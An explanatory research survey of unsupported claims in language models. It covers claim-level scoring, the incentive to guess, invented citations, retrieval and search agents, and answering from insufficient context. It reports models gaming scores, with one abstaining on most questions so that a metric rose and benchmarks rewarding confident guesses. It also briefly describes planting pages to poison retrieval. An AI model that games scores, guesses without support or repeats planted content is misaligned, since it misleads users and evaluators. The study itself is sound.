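# Retrieval and decoding methods against unsupported claims in large language models: how they work and where they fail

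## What an unsupported claim is and why models make them

Large language models are programs that continue text. They can answer questions, summarise documents and write essays, and their output is usually fluent and often correct. They also produce claims that no evidence supports, such as an invented birthday, court case or plausibly titled journal article. This is commonly called hallucination, but researchers use that word in several incompatible senses. This report uses the narrower term *unsupported claim*, which means a factual statement that the chosen evidence does not support, whether or not it is true.

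Developers can use retrieval or decoding methods to try to reduce such claims without retraining the model. Retrieval fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Decoding methods change the rule that picks each next word.

### From scores to sentences

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises e to each logit and divides each result by their sum. Suppose a sentence has reached "The bridge opened in" and the only possible next tokens are three years, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. *Decoding* is the rule that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability,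 so the year with 24% appears in about one answer in four. The model then appends the token and repeats the calculation.

A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state this way, without a document to read. It is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusted, which contain no list of facts with sources attached. The finished sentence doesn't show whether a probability of 67% reflects a date that the training texts repeated hundreds of times or only a general tendency toward years in which many bridges opened.

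A *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) system searches for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input as *context* before the model answers.

### Supported and true

Suppose a user asks when the fictional Tessel Bridge opened, how long its main span is, who designed it and what it carries. The search returns one passage: "The Tessel Bridge opened in 1932. Its main span measures 310 metres." The year is right, but the span is really 301 metres because the writer swapped two digits. The model's answer contains four claims.

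| Claim in the answer | In the passage | In the world | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | 1932 | 1932 | supported and true |
| Its main span measures 310 metres | 310 metres | 301 metres | supported but false |
| Ilse Marten designed it | nothing | Ilse Marten | unsupported but true |
| It carries a railway | nothing | a road only | unsupported and false |

*Factuality* is agreement with the world, so the claims about the year and the designer are factual. *Context-faithfulness* is agreement with the text the model received, so the claims about the year and the span are faithful. The test for support is *entailment*, which means that if the text is true, the claim must be true too. A perfectly faithful system would still repeat the wrong span because the text contains it. A reader who has only the passage cannot tell that the designer is correct and the railway is made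 up, so an unsupported claim is a problem even when it is true.

Whether a claim is supported depends on the evidence it is checked against. If the engineer's own signed drawings replace the passage, the span claim loses its support and the designer claim gains it. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) define support as backing from a source that users trust, and leave aside whether the statement is universally true. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors from faithfulness errors, and includes departures from the user's instructions in the faithfulness category. *HalluLens* (2025) adds deviation from the training data as another standard. A "hallucination rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows which evidence the raters used.

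Lack of support also comes in two forms. If the answer had put the opening in 1935, the passage would contradict it, whereas the passage contains nothing about the railway. The grading instructions in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) label these cases "contradicted" and "not enough information", and count both as failures. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) tested six models on three kinds of long-form prompt and found that claims without backing in the retrieved evidence far outnumbered claims that the evidence contradicted, so a checker that looks only for contradictions would miss most of the failures.

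### Scoring a long answer

A long answer usually mixes supported and unsupported information. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did too, so even a sentence is too large a unit to score as supported or unsupported. Evaluators usually split an answer into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that can be checked separately, then check each one and report the share that lacks support. The bridge answer has four atomic claims and two lack support, so its unsupported rate is 50%. Its rate of false claims is also 50%, but the false claims are not the same two.

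FActScore made this procedure standard. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people, had annotators split each text into atomic facts, and had other annotators compare each relevant fact with English Wikipedia. The score is the average share of supported facts. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which replaced the annotators with a language model that runs Google searches. SAFE also extended the method beyond biographies.

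Splitting answers into claims by machine works well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 machine-split claims by hand. One claim misstated the original answer, and 13 made no sense without the claims around them.

Checking claims is harder, even for people. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that three labels were annotation errors, five concerned subjective statements, and one involved inconsistent information within Wikipedia. The evidence used for checking matters even more. Jafari and colleagues reused the 183 biography subjects with newer models and found only 6% to 14% of claims supported. Models from 2024 and 2025 are unlikely to be four times worse than the ChatGPT of 2023, so the gap probably comes from the evidence. The annotators could consult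 Wikipedia, while the automatic judge saw only the passages that a search had returned. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that, in a reproduction of five training methods, changing the evidence source or the judging model affected the scores more than any of the methods did.

Scoring an answer by its share of supported claims also favors short answers, since an answer with one safe claim scores 100%. F1@K, a measure introduced with SAFE, corrects for this by setting a target of K supported claims. With S supported claims out of T, precision is S/T, recall is S/K with a ceiling of 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. At K = 20, the one-claim answer drops to about 0.10, while an answer with 24 supported claims out of 30 gets 0.89. The score depends on K, which someone has to choose. *HalluLens* quotes results for GPT-4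 Turbo of 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. The correction doesn't stop padding either. Amatya and colleagues point out that common metrics count any supported claim, relevant or not. When they removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that answers at length.

The failure rate also depends on whether claims or whole answers are counted. *EvoTrustRAG* counts a whole answer as a failure if any claim in it lacks support. If each claim fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, and each answer has 20 claims, the failure rate is 5% per claim and 64% per answer.

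*Abstention* means declining to answer, or stating that the evidence is lacking. If a system has only the bridge passage and is asked who designed the bridge, it can abstain by replying that the passage doesn't name the designer. FActScore leaves abstentions out of its average, so a model can raise its score by answering less often. Amatya and colleagues found a clear case of this in a model trained for factuality. It declined most of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and its published score rose because the metric ignored refusals. Evaluations that report an error rate should therefore also report the abstention rate.

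Many proposed warning signs are numbers, such as a confidence value for each claim. *AUROC* measures how well such a number separates good items from bad ones. It is the chance that a random good item gets a higher score than a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.9 to the bridge's opening year, 0.7 to the designer, 0.6 to the span and 0.3 to the railway. Both true claims score higher than both false ones, so the confidence has an AUROC of 1 for truth. Its AUROC for support is only 0.75, because the unsupported designer scores higher than the supported span, which puts one of the four possible pairs in the wrong order.

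### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why a model trained on accurate text can still write falsehoods, and why later training does not fully fix the problem. By hallucination they mean a plausible falsehood, so their argument is about truth and only indirectly about support. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

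The argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Assume that every training text is true. Now turn writing into judging: mix true statements half and half with random plausible falsehoods, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

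Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of errors, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong for each person. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. So if a model cannot tell true statements from false ones on some subject, it will also make errors when it writes about that subject. A model can learn to recognise correct spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn.

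For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once are used to estimate how many never appeared. This method comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to approximate the chance that the next item will be new. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The FActScore data are consistent with this, since ChatGPT's share of supported facts fell from 80% for the most familiar people to 16% for the rarest.

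None of this makes falsehoods inevitable, since a model that always replies "I don't know" never states one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the argument alongside a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can match the truth on all inputs. The two positions differ mainly over whether abstaining counts as a failure. *The System Hallucination Scale* also lists training on human ratings as a separate cause, since raters prefer answers that agree with them.

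Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small p is. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave a little. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

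In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple fix on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. On 4,326 SimpleQA questions, this reduced wrong answers for all four models but also lowered accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro went from 71% correct to 61%, but its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost a point. The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize a method that reduces wrong answers. It does not measure how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from being scored this way.

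Changing the reward in training is a more direct test. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving moderate credit for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But when Amatya and colleagues retrained a model under a similar reward, the model collapsed into refusing to answer in several runs.

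Retrieval helps with rare facts but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A system that can look up a birthday doesn't need to have seen it in training, and measurements show fewer errors with search than without it. But Kalai and colleagues note that their result on grading holds for any language model, including one with retrieval. When the search doesn't settle the question, guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Some questions have no answer that any search could find. The bridge passage names no designer, so it is not *sufficient context*, meaning context with enough information to answer definitely. A test that scores only accuracy would give a lucky guess of "Ilse Marten" the same credit as the year, which the passage supports.

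### Invented references in the scientific record

Non-existent references can be counted in real papers because a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases, cleaned up the references that failed and searched again, then looked for the remainder in Google Scholar. Some references would fail such a search anyway, for reasons like bad formatting, so they took the failure rate from before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly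 social science and law. Extending the trend to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 non-existent citations for 2025.

Most of the affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that their authors accepted a model's suggestions without looking them up. Reviewers also caught few of the invented references. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85% of them remained in the journal version.

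The total is an estimate for a whole population of papers, and it assumes that ordinary matching errors stayed at their old level. That assumption matters because *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier figure of 17% unresolvable citations after tracing much of it to errors in reading PDF files. A separate audit in *The Lancet* found a far lower count of 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, with one paper in 458 affected in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that this audit verified references that carried a DOI or a PubMed number, and an invented reference will often have neither. This probably explains part of the gap. The size of the problem is therefore very uncertain, but both audits found a steep rise.

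Frequent errors in references are surprising under the theory above. Authors publicise their work, so a title usually appears in many places and should not count as a rare fact. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the errors occur because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A lookup can catch a title that does not exist, but Zhao and colleagues consider it more common, and harder to detect, for a model to cite a real work for a claim that the work does not make.

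## Finding evidence: how retrieval works and what it misses

A model can write an answer supported by documents only if the search finds the right ones. Most current systems build on a design from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020), which gave retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) its name.

### From question to passages to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits every document into short passages, often called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers also known as an embedding. Training moves a question's vector closer to the vectors of passages that answer it.

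When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector too. The system scores each passage by the inner product of the two vectors, multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. Suppose vectors had only two numbers and "When did the Tessel Bridge open?" became (1, 2). A passage with the vector (3, 1) would score 1×3 + 2×1 = 5, and one with (2, 0.8) would score 3.6. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and search software finds the highest scores approximately, without computing all of them. The system keeps the k highest-scoring passages, and Lewis and colleagues set k to 5 or 10 in training.

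They then turned the scores into probabilities in the same way that a model turns logits into probabilities. If x is the question, z a passage, and q(x) and d(z) their vectors, then

p(z|x) is proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x))

With only the two passages above, the weights are about 80% and 20%. The model reads the question with one passage at a time, and the probability of an answer y is the weighted sum over the top k passages:

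p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

If the model gives "1932" a probability of 90% after reading the higher-scoring passage and 10% after reading the other, the total probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. A variant recomputes this sum at every token, so one sentence can draw on several passages.

Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the answering model together, without labels showing which passage to retrieve. Training therefore favors any passage that makes the right answer more probable, whether or not the passage entails it. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model still answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages and others from knowledge stored in the model's parameters, and the output doesn't show which.

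Current systems usually drop the weighted sum and paste all k passages into the input, where the model reads them together with the question. This lets the model combine facts from different passages, but the 80% and 20% weights are no longer used, and only the order of the passages reflects their scores. Many systems also add reranking. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a pipeline of chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation, in which the reranker scores the retrieved passages again and keeps only the best. Other systems use hybrid search, which combines vectors with BM25, an older method that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

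### Deciding when to search and what to trust

A single search at the start works poorly for long answers, because you can't tell from the question alone everything the answer will need. The search can also return useless passages that mislead the model. Several designs from 2023 and 2024 tried to control the search while the model was writing.

In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) used the model's own token probabilities to decide when to search. Their method, FLARE, has the model draft the next sentence without documents. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, the sentence stays. Otherwise the system searches, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in its input. The draft can serve as the search query, but if it wrongly says Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, the search may return pages that seem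 to confirm the error. FLARE therefore either deletes the low-probability words from the query or turns them into a question, such as which university Biden attended.

FLARE matched or beat the alternatives on four tasks with a GPT-3.5 model. It depends on low probability being a good sign of missing knowledge. DeepSeek-V3's three different answers about Kalai's birthday suggest that no single date had a high probability, so FLARE would probably have searched. It would not search if the model produced a falsehood with high probability.

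Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained the model itself to judge the evidence. They added special tokens to its vocabulary to label whether to search, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage fully, partly or not at all supports the sentence just written, and how useful the answer is. The model drafts a sentence from each retrieved passage in parallel, and the system ranks the drafts by their probability plus a weighted sum of the label scores. An operator who cares most about support can give that label more weight. The labels in the training data came from a smaller critic model that Asai and colleagues had trained to imitate GPT-4. The support label therefore predicts how GPT-4 would have rated the sentence, and it inherits GPT-4's mistakes.

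Corrective RAG (Yan, Gu and colleagues, *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, 2024) leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a small evaluator that first scores each retrieved passage against the question. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the evaluator labels the retrieval "correct", and the system cuts the passages into strips of a few sentences and discards the irrelevant strips. If all the passages score below a lower threshold, the evaluator labels the retrieval "incorrect", and the system discards the passages and searches the web. Otherwise, the system uses both the retrieved passages and web results.

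Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt corrective RAG with free components. It answered 54.4% of 1,385 questions about obscure subjects correctly, against 51.4% for plain RAG with the same model. Adding a fallback search of Wikipedia gave 53.2%, so the corrective search brought no overall gain in this setup, although a commercial search engine might have done better. Each result comes from a single run, and the differences are small.

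In nine cases, Yalavarthi also measured how much each word contributed to the evaluator's score, and names mattered most. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of his biography and lowered the score of a text about mitochondria. But a passage that correctly answered "Who directed Titanic?" got a low score, probably because the evaluator's training data contained few film titles. Nine cases are too few to establish the pattern, but it fits the results on a set of science questions. These questions rarely name a person, and the evaluator put 88% of them in the uncertain middle category.

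### Agents that search in a loop

Systems increasingly let the model direct the search. A search agent writes a query, reads the results, and either writes another query or answers. This helps most with multi-hop questions, which need facts from several documents. To find the river that runs through the birthplace of the Tessel Bridge's designer, a system has to find the designer, then the birthplace, then the river. The later searches need the names of the designer and the birthplace, which the original question doesn't contain.

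Early agents followed instructions in the prompt or learned from examples of good searches. Such examples are hard to collect in large numbers, according to *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025). Reinforcement learning removes the need for them, since the model tries many searches and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave a reward only when the final answer exactly matched the reference. The model writes out its reasoning and puts a query between two markers. The program then pauses the model, runs the search, inserts the results into the text and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model answers or reaches a step limit. Jin and colleagues excluded the inserted text from the training objective because the model hadn't written it. When they included it, average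 accuracy fell from 43% to 34%.

Across seven question sets, the 7-billion-parameter agent reached that 43%, against 30% for one-shot RAG and 18% for the model with no search. Part of the gain comes from the agent's training, which the RAG system did not have. The same training without search raised the model's score from 18% to about 28%. Repeated search clearly helps on MuSiQue, a set of hard multi-hop questions, where the agent scored 20% and both RAG and the model trained without search scored below 10%.

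*ReSearch* (2025) trained a similar agent, also without examples of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports that the *ReSearch* reward gave partial credit for overlapping words, and that more recent work adds a reward for each useful search step.

A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on whether the retrieved documents support it. An agent that finds nothing and guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that finds the evidence, so it has the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary tests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search*, warn that such training can reinforce unsupported conclusions that happen to be right. Their system, H-Search, trains the agent on each decision separately. A frozen copy of the model receives information on which needed documents the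 agent has found, which are missing, and whether it is safe to stop. The agent learns to make the choices this better-informed copy would make.

In a long search, earlier findings can get lost as the text grows. H-Search also keeps the search history, candidate documents and confirmed evidence in an outside program, called a "harness", which gives the model a fresh summary before each decision. Wang and colleagues compared several methods of searching all of Wikipedia, measuring each one's recall, the share of the needed documents that it finds.

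| Search method | HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (multi-hop) | Natural Questions | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, vectors | 31.8% | 27.3% | 64.3% | 42.0% |
| One search, vectors and BM25 | 41.1% | 26.0% | 67.4% | 44.8% |
| IRCoT, a prompted agent | 67.8% | 59.7% | 74.5% | 62.1% |
| FrugalRAG, a trained agent | 72.9% | 61.2% | 81.7% | 68.6% |
| H-Search | 83.9% | 88.2% | 82.0% | 79.8% |

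The three agents in the table use the same 27-billion-parameter model. Searching repeatedly helped far more than adding word matching to a single search, especially on multi-hop questions. Most of H-Search's advantage over the other agents seems to come from the harness, since the system reached 76.3% before this training. Even the best version missed about a fifth of the needed documents. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the extra documents improve the answers.

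### Passages that resemble an answer

A high similarity score means that a passage is about the same thing as the question, but the passage may not contain the answer. If someone asks who designed the Tessel Bridge, a passage that gives only its opening year and span will score well because it names and describes the bridge. Yalavarthi's results probably include a real case. For 40 questions about people's religion, the evaluator's most common verdict was "correct", yet the system answered only 5% of them correctly. Yalavarthi attributes this to passages that were about the right person but didn't state the religion. The scoring may also have been too strict, since it looked for set strings and could have rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

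Splitting documents can also separate a passage from the words that limit its meaning. Suppose a history of the bridge says, "The following figures describe the first bridge, which engineers replaced in 1961," and gives the span 150 words later. If the system cuts the text every 100 words, the span and the warning end up in different passages. A search for the span would then return the old bridge's figure, and the model's answer would match the text it received but describe the wrong bridge. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists alternatives to fixed cuts, including splitting by sentence, overlapping neighbouring passages ("sliding windows"), and "small-to-big" chunking, which typically matches the question against small pieces and then gives the model the larger text around them. These methods make a separation less likely, but a qualifier several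 pages away would still be missing.

### What vectors cannot return

Better encoders should reduce some of these errors, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that no amount of training can remove a limit on which combinations of documents can be retrieved. The proof considers a collection of n documents and assumes that, for every possible set of k of them, some query should return exactly that set. It also assumes that all vectors have length 1 and that each document in the set must outscore every document outside it by at least 2γ. Weller and colleagues require this gap because real data are noisy and search systems often store vectors in rounded form.

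The proof counts how many different queries fit into the space. Take two different sets, S and T. Some document i is in S but not in T, and some document j is in T but not in S. The query for S has to score i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T has to do the reverse. Since scores are inner products, this is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. So every set needs its own query vector at that distance from all the others. Now draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. With d numbers per vector, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small balls fit. Writing C(n, k) for the number of possible sets, this gives

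C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, vectors need at least 12 numbers to be able to return any pair of documents, 425 for any set of 100, and 3,296 for any set of 1,000. The largest vectors in research have about 4,096 numbers, and web-scale search often uses fewer than 1,000. The bound is therefore an obstacle when a query should return hundreds of documents, but not when it needs only one or two.

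Vectors also need more numbers than the theorem's minimum. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test, without using any text, and found that returning every pair from 100 documents took more than 18 numbers per vector, while the theorem requires only 4. Extending a curve fitted to these small experiments, they estimate that vectors of 1,024 numbers fail at about 4 million documents, even for pairs. This estimate is much less certain than the theorem because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

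The LIMIT dataset tests real encoders on 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. All the correct documents come from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every pair within it. Leading encoders struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100. When the collection was cut to those 46 documents, the best encoder still placed less than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. Training an encoder on similar questions barely helped.

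The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. Weller and colleagues found that vectors of 12 numbers can handle the 46-document version if someone fits them to the test, while the encoders they tested used 1,024 or more. The encoders' failure on this small version therefore suggests a problem with how they learn to represent text, in addition to any limit from vector size.

Other methods solved the same task but have their own limits. BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full dataset because the questions and documents share exact words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score on the small version fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most encoders. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents at once and answered all 1,000 questions correctly. But a language model can't read a collection of millions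 for every question, so it normally reranks the results of a first search and can't recover a document which that search missed. The proof also doesn't show which combinations will fail. Questions that join unrelated conditions are the most likely to, and search agents now write many of them.

### False, outdated and conflicting sources

Similarity scores don't measure truth, so the passage with the wrong span for the Tessel Bridge would still rank at or near the top for a question about the span. Someone who wants a system to repeat a false claim can exploit this by publishing a page that follows the wording of a likely question and then answers it wrongly. An evaluator that mainly matches names would probably accept that page. Yan and colleagues tried to limit unreliable material by preferring sites such as Wikipedia in their web search. This helps against planted pages but also leaves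 out smaller sources that may be the only ones to report a fact.

Sources also go out of date. Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the stored documents updates a system's answers without retraining the model, but someone has to keep those documents current. Jin and colleagues' 2025 experiments still searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so an agent using it could name a minister who had left office years before and cite a real passage as support.

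When retrieved passages disagree, neither way of combining them determines which is correct. The weighted sum gives the most weight to the passage most similar to the question, and putting all the passages in the input leaves the model to resolve the conflict.

### A test on the day's news

Questions about news test all of this at once, because the facts are too recent to be stored in the model's parameters and reports often differ. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, a language model wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each of the 2,100 questions had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation.

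Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69.0%. Much of this accuracy came from search. When Suzgun and colleagues switched search off, accuracy on the North American questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Having answer options to choose from also helped. In a one-day comparison, average accuracy dropped from 87% to about 71% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, which is closer to how people use them.

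Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from searches that found nothing sufficiently relevant. Another 32.7% came from a source on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct source, and in 8.2% the model overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. These shares are rough, because three language models assigned the categories and all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The categories also don't fully separate the search engine's failures from the model's, since the model writes the queries and chooses among the results. Still, failing to find the right source was clearly a much more common problem than misreading it.

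Errors that come from using a different source are hard to catch because the model usually reports that source faithfully. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the model gave the figure of 10–12% found on English-language maritime pages. A checker that compared the answer with the retrieved page would find it supported. The answer may also be true, since the test counted answers as correct only if they agreed with the BBC. In another question, the article said the India–Bangladesh border was 2,500 miles long, and the test penalised the usual figure of 4,096 km, which is slightly longer.

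Hindi had the lowest accuracy for every chatbot, 79% overall against 89–91% for the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site, which suggests that their searches often turned up English sources and missed the local report. The gap was probably wider because all queries came from servers in the United States, which may have favored English results, and because BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are harder to find in any language. But Hindi still trailed when Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic. The problem may extend beyond Hindi. *Web search in Latin America* (2026), which used questions based on news headlines, reports that language models draw on less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

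Suzgun and colleagues also tested chatbots on questions with false premises. They changed one fact in each of 100 English questions and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". For example, one article described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked about the six survivors. One of the options matched the article's description of the dead. Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on the normal questions from the same days scored 19–70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 did worst and accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

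Models that noticed more of the false premises did not always answer more questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but got only 46% of the questions right, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and got 70% right, often because its search found the correct facts anyway. The sample is small, and the researchers designed the errors to mislead, so the rates for ordinary users' mistakes could be quite different.

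## Writing from evidence: why answers depart from the retrieved text

After a search, the model has a question and a set of passages. Its answer can lack support because the passages don't contain enough information and the model answers anyway. It can also lack support because the passages do contain enough and the model writes something they don't back. The overall rate is

P(unsupported) = P(insufficient) × P(answers anyway) + P(sufficient) × P(misuses it)

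Suppose the context is insufficient for 20% of questions, and the model answers 60% of those instead of abstaining. When the context is sufficient, it misuses the evidence 5% of the time. The share of questions that get unsupported answers is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, and three-quarters of those answers come from answering without enough evidence. Retrieving sufficient context for every question would reduce the rate to 5%, while always abstaining when context is insufficient would reduce it to 4% with the same search. Both calculations assume that the other rates stay fixed, which they may not, since a question that is hard to search for can also have evidence that is hard to read.

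The formula counts a lucky guess as unsupported. It does not penalize abstaining when the context was sufficient, so a system that refused every question would get a perfect score of zero.

### Answering without enough evidence

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, measured these failures separately in real models. They call a context sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. The answer doesn't have to be true or known in advance. The passage that gives the Tessel Bridge's span as 310 metres is sufficient for a question about the span, although the figure is wrong. A model may have to combine several facts, but the text has to contain the links between them. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille,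 it becomes sufficient. Inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whole datasets automatically. They first tested it on 115 cases that people had labelled, including passages that mentioned the right names without answering the question. With one worked example in the prompt, its labels matched the human ones in 93% of cases. Checking whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the text gave 81%, but a working system can't run that check because it doesn't have the correct answer. The model made eight errors in only 115 cases, so its accuracy on similar material could easily be a few points higher or lower than 93%.

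The human-labelled cases also give real values for the formula. The context was insufficient in 45.2% of them.

| Model | Answered with insufficient context | Wrong with sufficient context | Unsupported overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26.9% | 17.5% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 12.7% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 14.3% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.2% | 25.4% | 34% |

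The last column combines the two rates using the formula. Gemini 1.5 Flash is slightly ahead because it abstained most often when the evidence was missing, even though three other models made better use of sufficient context. With a perfect search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be far ahead. The counts behind these rates are small, with 3.2% representing two wrong answers. The "wrong with sufficient context" column may also include some answers that were faithful to the source, because Joren and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer, which the source sometimes contradicts.

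Supplying documents made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

The fall in abstention is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, so refusing to answer from memory was often sensible. FreshQA also comes with hand-picked web pages, and the rater judged 77.4% of the resulting contexts sufficient. A perfect system would have abstained on the other 22.6%, which is not far from Gemini's 18.6%. Models often answer the wrong questions, though. In the human-labelled cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered half the questions it should have declined.

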